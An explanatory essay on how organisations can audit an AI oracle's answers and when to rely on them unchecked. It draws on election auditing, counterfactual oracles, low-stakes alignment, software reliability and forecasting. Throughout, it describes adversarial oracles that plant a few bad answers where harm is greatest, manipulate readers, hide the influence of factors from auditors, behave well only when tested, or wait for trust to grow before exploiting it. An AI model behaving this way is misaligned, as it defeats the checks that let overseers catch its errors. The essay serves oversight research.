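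The number of checks needed to detect a given share of bad answers hardly depends on the total number of answers. Aslam and colleagues compare this to sand with a few black grains mixed in, where you can learn as much from a handful about a beach as about a bucket. If an upgraded oracle gave a million answers a month and 1.5% of them were bad, 200 checks would still almost certainly catch at least one. But 1.5% of a million is 15,000 bad answers, and an oracle that planted only 100 would very probably go undetected.

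Catching a few planted answers takes far more checks. By the formula in the same paper, staff would need about 2,600 checks to be 95% sure of catching at least one of ten bad answers, and 9,500 if there were only one. Random audits are therefore useful for finding common faults but likely to miss a single planted answer.

These figures assume that checkers catch every bad answer they examine. If they catch only 80%, 200 checks give 95% confidence only if there are at least about 186 bad answers, rather than 150. *IMMACULATE* (2026) considers a more extreme case in audits of whether a company is running a language model as promised. If one response in ten is dishonest and the test detects only 1% of those, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits. That is still very few for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

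An organisation that finds one bad answer in a random check of its oracle still doesn't know which others are bad. It needs a rule for widening the investigation, similar to the one election auditors follow after a bad result. It also has to hold back the month's answers until the audit is over, or it will learn about the fault after acting on the answers.

Sampling within one long answer has the same weakness. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who checks a random sample of the claims in a long document, a few of which are false. Suppose a report contains 500 claims, five of them false, and a checker verifies 20. The checker will find no false claims 81% of the time. If half of all such reports contain five false claims and the rest contain none, a clean check raises the chance that a report is free of false claims only from 50% to 55%.

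### Checking high-stakes answers more often

A uniform audit is as likely to check an answer used in a newsletter as one used in a hospital's dosing software, so an adversarial oracle would put its few bad answers where they do the most harm. Election auditors face the same problem because voting precincts differ in size.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, use the example of a 2004 congressional race in Ohio with 640 precincts, which had between 132 and 1,637 votes each. They assume that the winner led by 1% and that a cheat wouldn't dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct. Corrupting the seven largest precincts would then be enough to swing the result, and auditing 93 precincts at random would have a 67% chance of catching at least one of them. If the precincts were all the same size, the cheat would have to corrupt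 16, and the same audit would have a 92% chance of catching at least one.

Their remedy is to audit larger precincts more often. Applied to answers, it means checking an answer that could do harm L with probability

1 − e^(−L/w),

where w is a number that sets how strict the audit is. The chance that a set of bad answers all escape is then e^(−H/w), where H is the total harm they could do. The oracle gains nothing by dividing the harm differently, because one bad answer with L = 100 is as likely to escape as ten with L = 10. If w is a third of the total harm the organisation wants to guard against, the audit has at least a 95% chance of catching any set of bad answers that could do that much.

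Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers have L = 1,000,000 and the rest have L = 10, and the organisation wants to catch any set of bad answers that could do harm of 1,000,000. It sets w at about 333,000, which gives each high-stakes answer a 95% chance of being checked and the others almost none. The audit uses about 95 of the 200 checks available each month and raises the chance of catching a single planted high-stakes answer from 2% to 95%. The staff could instead check all 100 high-stakes answers and use the other 100 checks on a random sample of the rest.

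Weighting stops helping when there are too many high-stakes answers. If 1,000 answers had L = 1,000,000, the staff could check at most one in five, so they would miss a single bad answer four times in five.

The method also needs an upper limit on the harm each answer could cause, set before the audit begins. In an election, the number of voters in a precinct provides this limit. For an oracle's answers, people have to estimate it from the question and from what they plan to do with the answer, and they shouldn't leave the estimate to the oracle. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested language models that had to report how much various factors had influenced their answers. When reporting a higher influence made an audit more likely, the models more often reported that a factor with real influence had none. The effect was clearest in the two strongest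 models. Giving every factor a minimum chance of an audit, regardless of the report, removes the incentive to hide its influence.

A minimum chance of being checked is also useful alongside screening, because answers that look ordinary may still be examined. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an AI reviewer flags suspicious answers, and a judge examines all the flagged ones and a random share of the others. If the reviewer flags 100 of the 10,000 answers, staff could check those and 100 of the remaining 9,900. Each bad answer they find among the unflagged ones would stand for 99 bad answers, so finding two would suggest that the reviewer missed about 198. The estimate is rough, since finding one instead of two would halve it.

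### How checks can improve answers that nobody checks

Ticket inspectors deter fare dodging even among passengers they never check. If a ticket costs €3, the fine is €100 and inspectors check one passenger in 20, dodging the fare costs €5 on average, so buying a ticket is cheaper.

The same reasoning could apply to an oracle that can't tell which of its answers people will check. If each answer has a 2% chance of being checked, the penalty needed to deter a bad answer is more than 49 times what the oracle would gain if that answer went unchecked. That may be possible if the gain is something small, such as the computing power it saves by guessing. If the gain is control over the people who read its answers, there may be no penalty large enough.

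The alternative is to make the gain zero. This is the idea behind the counterfactual oracle, which is meant to answer as if nobody will read what it writes. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that at least one of the answers an oracle could give would lead people to release it, and that it wants to get out. Their design works as follows:

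1. People ask for a number F that will become known later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, o, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer for good. The chance of this is small.
4. If the draw hides the answer, a program waits until F is known, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.
5. If not, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

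The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is the score.

The score has to favour honest answers, as the negative squared error, −(F − o)², does. Suppose the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An answer of 15 is always off by 5 and scores −25. An answer of 20 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50. The oracle does best by giving the average it actually expects, and Armstrong and O'Rourke show that a family of scoring rules has this property.

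The formula also removes the motive to manipulate. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. If the answer stays hidden, it can't influence anyone. The oracle can therefore earn reward only by being accurate when its answer is hidden, and because it doesn't know when that will be, it has to try to be accurate every time.

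### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If it was public, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of

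0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from the hidden cases. Its error on those cases fell to zero, but its error on published predictions didn't, because the network was still predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

Accepting that error avoids a self-fulfilling prophecy. A published prediction of 10.5 for the same company would have come exactly true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would learn to predict 10.5. In a more complex setting there could be several such prophecies, and the oracle would in effect choose which one came true.

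The experiment shows that the training method works as the formula predicts. It provides no evidence about whether the method would restrain an oracle that could manipulate people, because the network it used, with one layer of 128 artificial neurons, can't plan.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer may not describe the actual world, because it assumes that nobody learns the answer, which becomes false once somebody does. How much this matters depends on the question. A regulator who asks whether a bank will fail probably wants to know what would happen without the forecast, but an investor who wants next year's actual profit would have to work out the effect of publication separately. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes making several predictors compete, with scores designed to remove the incentive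 to influence the outcome.

### Most answers unchecked, but not unsupported

If the draw hides 2% of the answers in the running example, people use about 9,800 a month without checking any of them. They can't use the other 200, but a program scores those without using staff time. This directly challenges the premise that only a full check makes the risk of acting on an answer acceptable. The scores on the hidden answers are evidence about how accurate the used answers are, because the oracle had the same reason to be accurate in both.

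People might be able to score answers that no program can. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that consults a person about a tiny share of its decisions, say 0.001%, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said to do. At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 answers a month would review one about every ten months. The reviewer could spend weeks on that answer, since the system acts on its prediction without waiting for the review.

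Christiano gives two reasons not to let the checking rate fall to zero. The system needs examples of human judgement to learn from, and people who never review anything forget how. A more basic limitation is that even a perfect prediction of a person's verdict reproduces that person's mistakes. If reviewers overlook 80% of well-hidden security holes, a system that predicts their approval will let the same holes through.

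### What the counterfactual oracle needs

A program must be able to score the answers without anyone reading them, as it can with forecasts of prices, rainfall or election results. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. Asking 10,000 such questions a month would require about 200 trials a month.

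This method works even less well for plans and designs. To score a bridge design that nobody is allowed to see, a machine would have to build or simulate the bridge, and the oracle would then have an incentive only to pass that test.

The organisation also has to do without the hidden answers. If the first oracle expects the organisation to ask a second oracle the same question, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think people would find this rule hard to follow, because they want answers to all their questions and would tend to rephrase a question and ask it again.

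Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Suppose two firms each have a counterfactual oracle predicting the profit of the company that would have earned 6. Each oracle predicts as if its own answer were hidden but the other firm's were public. If one predicts 6, the other should predict 7.8, the first should then predict 8.88, and so on until both predict 10.5. The predictions are self-fulfilling again, even though each firm followed the procedure. The firms could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are hidden at once, but they would have to know about each other and agree to this.

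An oracle's goal must also be limited to the answer it is giving now. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI trying to be accurate over the long term would gain by making the world more predictable. Such an oracle gets no immediate reward for a published answer, but the answer might change the world in a way that makes later questions easier.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, depends on the same condition. It can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as the names of 32 research projects. People always read its choice, so the organisation can judge that choice by funding the named project and another picked at random, then comparing the results. But if the oracle cares about later rewards, it could combine several harmless choices into a harmful message. It can also make its own answer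 come true. Suppose it is asked which of 26 companies will earn the most, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If the best company would otherwise have earned 25 and the sixth best 20, naming the sixth would raise its profit to 26, so the oracle could name any of the top six and be right.

### Does training produce the right motive?

A trained oracle may end up pursuing something other than what its reward formula rewards. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this among the problems the design leaves unsolved. In the discussion below the post, its author contrasts an oracle that tries to be close to the truth with one that tries to get a good score recorded. Only the second would tamper with the scoring if it could, but as long as neither can, both behave identically and nobody can tell them apart from their training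 results.

Commenters there disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle whose aims extend beyond the current question. One argued that it would not, because standard training adjusts the system to reduce its error on the current answer, which should remove any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for an advantage later. Another replied that systems with longer-term aims might be simpler or more natural for training to find. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle would plausibly care only about the current answer by default, but that nobody can guarantee this or test for it with current methods.

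Random selection guarantees that the oracle can't behave well in training and systematically worse in use, as long as it can't predict which answers the draw will hide. The hidden answers are then a fair sample of all its answers. But this guarantee covers only average behavior. If the draw hides one answer in 50, an oracle that gave one manipulative answer a month would have one hidden, and scored badly, only about once in 50 months. By then people would have read and perhaps acted on the other 49.

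### When errors are cheap enough to learn from

Forty-nine bad answers may be tolerable if none of them does much damage. Christiano formalises this condition in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, a small number of decisions cannot do serious harm.

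Under this condition, an organisation doesn't have to foresee every situation in which its oracle might go wrong. When the questions change, the oracle may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses grow large. Suppose the newsletter oracle starts getting one subject line in ten wrong, and staff check a random 2% of its output. After 1,500 lines they have checked about 30, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of those was bad. About 150 bad lines have gone out by then. At 10 units of harm each, the total harm is 1,500 units, compared with the 120,000 units that a year's subject lines are worth.

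Christiano's formal goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to stay within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Because of the square root, four times as many decisions double the limit on total loss, so the limit on average loss per decision halves. An organisation can lower the limit by retraining more often as well as by avoiding risky questions. If it retrains the newsletter oracle monthly, the worst possible loss before a correction is 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 units. If it retrains daily, the worst possible loss is about 3,300 units.

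Mathematicians can prove a limit of this form for simple kinds of learning system, but for neural networks Christiano argues only that something similar is likely. The argument also assumes an accurate measure of how good each decision was, so it doesn't help with errors that checkers consistently miss. A situation can also be low-stakes at every step and still end badly. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards prevent any sudden change but things deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

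Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to build a realistic case that meets the condition. In it, an AI company uses one copy of a system as an oracle, which advises researchers but can't run code. Another copy does research in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each run of perhaps 12 hours. The company uses AI debate to assess every answer and keeps retraining both copies on the results. Buhl and colleagues still don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind, partly because a system might avoid showing its best strategies in training. They also say that the argument for retraining fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can do great harm.

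Retraining changes only future answers. If the hospital installs a faulty dosing program and patients die, retraining can't undo those deaths. A random audit would have had a 2% chance of catching the fault beforehand. Hospitals can make some decisions easier to reverse, for instance by trying a new program on one ward while a pharmacist confirms every dose. But that is a way of checking the answer before relying on it, and it takes up the pharmacist's time.

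An organisation that uses some answers whose effects can be undone and some whose effects can't has to divide its checks between them. If it reserves 150 of its 200 monthly checks for the irreversible ones, it can safely use at most 150 of those a month. Using the other 50 checks on a random sample of the reversible answers would give it a 95% chance of finding a fault only if the fault affected at least about 6% of them.

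## Relying on the oracle's track record

If random checks keep finding nothing wrong, the oracle builds a track record, and the organisation may decide to believe its other answers without checking them. People often rely on track records in this way. A nurse doesn't test a thermometer before every reading, and patients take pills they couldn't analyse.

If this is reasonable, it is another exception to the premise that only a full check makes the risk of acting on an answer acceptable. The size of the exception depends on how low an error rate the record can establish and whether the next answer is like the ones in the record.

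### How a novice can judge an expert

Someone who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. It lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of them, including their formal qualifications
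- their interests and biases
- how often they have been right before

Most of these are weaker when the expert is an oracle. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may come from a skilled debater who knows no more than the opponent, and a superhuman oracle could be the most skilled debater anyone has met. Agreement from a second source supports an answer only if that source agrees more often when the first is right. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. Suppose a second AI agrees with 95% of the oracle's good answers. Its agreement is no evidence that an answer is good if it also agrees with 95% of the bad ones, but it nearly doubles the odds if it agrees with only half of them.

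As an example of bias, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An oracle's bias could instead come from its training, which may have rewarded it for answers that people approve of.

Goldman thinks the track record may be the novice's best evidence. Some past answers become easy to judge later, even if the novice couldn't judge them when they were given. Hardly anyone can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the mechanic has been. Because there are many possible faults and repairs, a mechanic who keeps getting it right is probably not guessing.

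Goldman accepts that novices often can't get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified view when experts disagree. An organisation with an oracle has an easier task in one respect, because it can collect the record itself and only has to find out how often the oracle is wrong, rather than choose between rival experts.

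### The 3/n rule

Auditors use the Rule of Three to choose a sample size, but it also works in reverse. If staff check n answers picked at random and all of them are good, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 5% when the error rate q is about 3/n.)

| Clean checks | Error rate is below | Bad answers a month, at most | Time needed at 200 checks a month |
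|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 | 1 month |
| 2,400 | 0.125% | 12.5 | 1 year |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 12.5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,250 years |

The newsletter's subject lines are worth using unchecked if fewer than one in ten is bad. Thirty clean checks are enough to establish that, and the staff could do them in a week. The hospital's dosing software broke even at an error rate of one in a million. Establishing that rate requires about three million clean checks, which would take the organisation more than 1,200 years.

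The rule assumes that the checkers would catch any bad answer they examined, and that they find none. If one of the 200 answers is bad, the limit rises from 3/n (1.5%) to about 4.7/n (2.4%), and the staff need to check about 116 more answers, and find no more bad ones, to bring it back to 1.5%.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem by the 1980s, when many critical systems depended on software. They usually required such systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would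 still wait 114 years.

Butler and Finelli found one case in which enough testing is theoretically possible. If a system receives an input only once a month, and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, they can simulate all the operation they need in 16 days. But someone also has to check whether each output was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the program. An oracle could likewise produce three million test answers easily, but checking them at five hours each would take 15 million hours.

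Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should therefore put the chance of another 1,000 at only 50%, and the chance of another 99,000 at 1%. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure before putting the chance of another billion at 50%.

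Correcting faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time between failures rose by a factor of only about 3.7. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so testers remove them early and then spend most of their time waiting for rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Retraining an oracle on its known mistakes probably has similarly diminishing returns.

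Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 in the 1980s, but *Design for Validation* quotes its head of avionics admitting that it could not fully verify the reliability of the aircraft's software. Under guidance for British nuclear plants, by contrast, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence, so designers had to add separate safety systems.

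In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and say that its basic message still holds, but that they never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. The limit depends on what evidence people can collect. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical, so more of the doubt was about whether the test results were judged correctly. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, was meant to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and a newer design was meant to fail at most once in a billion.

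### Starting with more than ignorance

The 3/n rule uses only the results of the checks. An organisation with other reasons to think its oracle is reliable can combine them with the results using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. These reasons then count like checks the staff have already done. If they are equivalent to 20,000 clean checks, the organisation needs only 10,000 more to conclude that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the wait falls from 12.5 years to just over four.

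The 20,000 is hard to justify. A developer might point out that its last ten models were all reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. If n out of n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new model isn't reliable enough. Even 11/12 may be too high, because, as they note, nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

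Evidence that a system makes no errors on some kind of question would be far more useful. Suppose a system's design gives people good reason to be 90% sure that it makes none. If they are wrong, the system has some unknown error rate. A very high rate would probably have shown up in 200 random checks, and a very low one does little damage. In the worst case, the error rate is about 1 in 200, and after 200 clean checks the chance that the next answer is bad is still only about 1 in 5,000. That is far below the 1.5% that the checks alone can guarantee.

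People can sometimes be 90% sure that a short program has no faults, because they can read it or prove it correct. It is much harder to see how anyone could be that sure about a large neural network, because nobody fully understands how one works.

A design can get around this by pairing the system people don't understand with a simple one they do. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable design reduces the evidence people need to simple arithmetic. Suppose an oracle recommends drug doses, and a short program blocks any dose above the safe maximum for the patient's weight. An overdose gets through only if the oracle recommends one and the program has a fault. If the oracle recommends an overdose once in 1,000 answers, and there is a 1% chance that the program has any fault at all, the chance of an overdose getting through is at most

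1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Establishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors, or 15 months. Establishing 1 in 100,000 from the oracle's record alone would take 125 years. But the program blocks only overdoses, so if the oracle recommends the wrong drug at a safe dose, the patient has only the oracle's record to rely on.

### When past answers are a poor guide

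All of this arithmetic assumes that the next answer comes from the same source as the answers in the record and is the same kind of answer. This assumption can fail in several ways.

A track record most commonly stops applying because the developer replaces the model. If a new version arrives every four months, the organisation never has more than 800 checks on the current one, so it can never show that the error rate is below about 0.4%. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure.

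Goldman argues that if experts have proved reliable, the people they train are probably reliable too. The same argument gives some reason to trust a new model if the developer's earlier models proved reliable, but perhaps not much, since the developer may have changed the training data, training method and model size all at once.

An organisation can recover part of a lost record by asking the new version the old questions. If staff have already settled 2,400 questions that each have one right answer, a program can mark the new version's answers in minutes. This works less well for designs and plans, where a different answer may also be good. It could also mislead if the old questions and their answers were in the new version's training data.

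Staff may also have built the record from the answers that were easiest to check. Suppose 6,000 of the month's answers are on easy topics, where 0.1% are bad, and 4,000 are on hard ones, where 5% are bad. There are about 206 bad answers in total. If the staff spend all 200 checks on easy answers, they will find no errors 82% of the time. If they pick answers at random, they will find none less than 2% of the time. Random audits therefore provide the best data for a record, and results from screening or customers' complaints shouldn't be mixed in. Staff should also count the answers they tried to check but couldn't settle. If they drop ten of these from a sample of 200, up to 5% of the sample could be bad without the record showing it.

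A good record can change the questions people ask. A firm that has used its oracle's designs for garden sheds without trouble may then ask for a footbridge, and later a road bridge. The record still consists mostly of sheds, even if each request seems a small step from the last. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody at the time knew how to use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

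Finally, the oracle may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a model the institute tested before release usually considered that it might be under evaluation. A model that considers this doesn't necessarily behave differently, but the possibility that it does makes any track record from tests weaker evidence.

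Suppose the staff think there is a 5% chance that their oracle is adversarial. If it can recognise tests, it will pass them whether or not it is adversarial, so after a thousand clean tests the chance is still 5%. Random checks on answers in real use are better evidence, because the oracle can't tell which answers the staff will pick. But if an adversarial oracle gives only one bad answer a month, each month's audit has a 2% chance of catching it. After a year of clean audits, the chance that the oracle is adversarial has fallen only to about 4%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism would start with a figure much higher than 5%, and a year of clean audits would do little to change their mind.

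### Forecasts

Forecasting avoids some of these problems because forecasts can be scored against what happens. If an oracle gives a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, nobody has to spend five hours checking the answer. An organisation could score 10,000 forecasts a month automatically, so the oracle's track record would grow 50 times faster than one based on 200 checks a month.

A 90% forecast of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry, so people judge forecasts in groups. Of 100 independent events that the oracle gave a 90% chance, about 90 should happen. If only 75 do, the oracle is almost certainly overconfident. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that this can't be the only test, because a forecaster can have a perfect record by answering only easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The post's solution is to compare forecasters on the same questions.

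The forecasting website Metaculus does this every season with a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
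| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Other comparisons also indicate that AI has roughly caught up. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

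So an organisation that would act on a professional's forecast without checking it now has about as much reason to act on one from the best bots. This is an exception to the limit on safe use, but it applies only to the particular team of bots that earned the record. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot. The record also goes out of date quickly. Someone relying on the mid-2025 results would have badly underrated the bots of 2026, and a new version could also be worse than its record suggests.

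A more basic limit is that people can check an oracle's forecasts only for the option they choose. Suppose a city asks an oracle about two sites for a clinic. The oracle forecasts 70 patients a day at the first and 50 at the second. The city builds on the first site, 70 patients a day arrive, and the oracle's record is perfect. If the second site would have attracted 100, nobody will find out. An oracle could have a perfect record and still give terrible advice if its forecasts were right only for the options it recommended. When the stakes are low, an organisation can test for this by sometimes choosing an option at random, but a city is unlikely to choose a clinic site that way.

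Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score for another reason. If an oracle says that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year, the dam will very probably stand even if the true chance is 1 in 100. Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored until 2050, when the same oracle will probably no longer be in use.

### Knowing when not to answer

A track record is more useful if the oracle also gives a confidence level with each answer, because people can then keep a separate record for each level. The best-known scientific example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that uses the sequence of amino acids in a protein chain to predict the shape the chain folds into. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold gives each part of the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100.

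Laboratories keep measuring new structures for their own purposes, so biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measurements it wasn't trained on. In a long-running contest called CASP, the organisers give predictors the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, so the predictors can't look up the answers. AlphaFold's confidence scores have been a good guide on average. Parts of a structure with high scores usually match the measurements closely. Parts with low scores often don't, and many of them have no fixed shape.

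Researchers have still found parts of predicted structures that had very high scores but were clearly wrong. A biologist choosing which experiment to run next can accept this, because a wrong structure wastes only the experiment. A company designing a drug around one small pocket in the protein has more to lose and would normally measure that pocket first. The record also covers only proteins that laboratories have been able to measure, which may be easier to predict than the rest. A score for a protein on its own may not apply once a drug binds to it and changes its shape.

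Some leading language models in 2026 still guess on a large share of the questions they can't answer, while others usually decline. This difference matters a lot to anyone who uses their answers unchecked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two oracles each know the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, and that every guess is wrong. The first guesses on half of the other 200, so 100 of its 900 answers are wrong, or 11%. The second guesses on only 5% of them, so 10 of its 810 answers are wrong, or 1.2%. Although the two oracles know the same amount, an unchecked answer from the first is about nine times as likely to be wrong.

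An organisation should therefore measure how often its oracle is wrong when it answers, as well as how many questions it gets right. A developer that advertises only the number of correct answers has a reason to train its model to guess instead of saying "I don't know", because only a guess has a chance of being counted as correct.

### A theorem about trust

Could an oracle be so good at declining that people could simply trust everything it did say? Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that this would have a price. They define three properties:

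- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. The proof adapts the famous arguments of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Suppose a system called A judges whether programs always stop, for every possible input, or might run for ever. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that works as follows:

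1. G receives a program P and a text T.
2. It checks whether T is a genuine step-by-step record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops.
3. If so, G runs P with P and T as the input, then gives a different output from the one P gave.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G always stops.

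But A can never reach that conclusion itself. If it did, there would be a record T of it doing so, and someone could run G on its own code and T. In step 3, G would then run itself on the same input and have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible. So A has to answer "don't know" about a program that the people who trust it can easily prove will stop.

Retraining A to recognise G doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new program that defeats the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks and for judging whether a program ever does anything on a list of harmful actions. They also prove a version for systems that answer with probabilities. Even if those probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, the system must decline to answer about some program that provably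 stops at least 99% of the time.

This probably matters very little to an organisation with an oracle, because the definitions are so strict. A system fails the test of human-level reasoning if there is a single problem that a person can solve and it can't, even if it solves every problem that anyone cares about. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and useful. Few customers will ask about G, although they suggest that questions requiring a system to reason about itself may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general.

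Their definition of trust is also much stronger than a track record can support. The proof depends on assuming that the oracle never makes a false claim, but after 30,000 clean checks, people can say only that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers is bad.

A careful organisation would also happily accept the limitation that the theorem implies, which is that a trusted and accurate oracle has to say "don't know" to some questions that people could answer. If people use it to look for harmful programs, it will fail to clear a few harmless ones, and staff will have to check those by hand. But the theorem does mean that a developer can't truthfully promise an oracle that is never wrong, that customers can assume is never wrong, and that can solve everything a person can.

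### How to extend trust and when to withdraw it

An organisation that wants to use some answers on the strength of the record can proceed as follows:

1. Keep a separate record for each model version and each kind of question, using only answers picked at random from real use.
2. Work out the highest error rate that each record allows, which is 3/n if there are no bad answers and about 4.7/n if there is one.
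3. Use an answer unchecked only if it would still be worth using at that error rate.
4. Write down in advance what will end the arrangement.

With a clean record, the third step comes to a simple cap on the stakes. Using an answer unchecked is worthwhile if v is greater than qL, and q is at most 3/n, so L should be no more than

n × v ÷ 3.

If an answer brings an average benefit of 1, a record of 200 clean checks supports unchecked use where the harm from a bad answer, L, is at most about 67. After a year, with 2,400 clean checks, this cap rises to 800. The newsletter's L of 10 falls below the cap almost immediately, but the dosing software's L of 1,000,000 will always exceed it.

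Separate records grow more slowly. If the staff divide 200 checks equally among ten kinds of question, each record has only 20 checks after a month, and the cap is about 7. A combined record would show only the average error rate, which could hide a high rate on the kind of question with the highest stakes. A better solution is to build records only for the few kinds of question where the organisation most wants to stop checking.

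A cap that rises with the oracle's track record protects against honest errors. But an adversarial oracle could wait until the cap was high enough to be worth exploiting, so the organisation also needs a fixed cap, set at a loss it could survive. The British nuclear guidance set a similar ceiling, which no program could exceed, however good the evidence for it.

Unchecked use should stop immediately when a new model version replaces the old one, because the new version has no track record. It should also stop immediately if an error looks deliberate, such as a well-hidden security hole in an otherwise perfect program, because the arithmetic above no longer applies if the oracle is choosing its errors. The same is true if the checkers start missing planted errors, since recent clean results may then only reflect careless checking.

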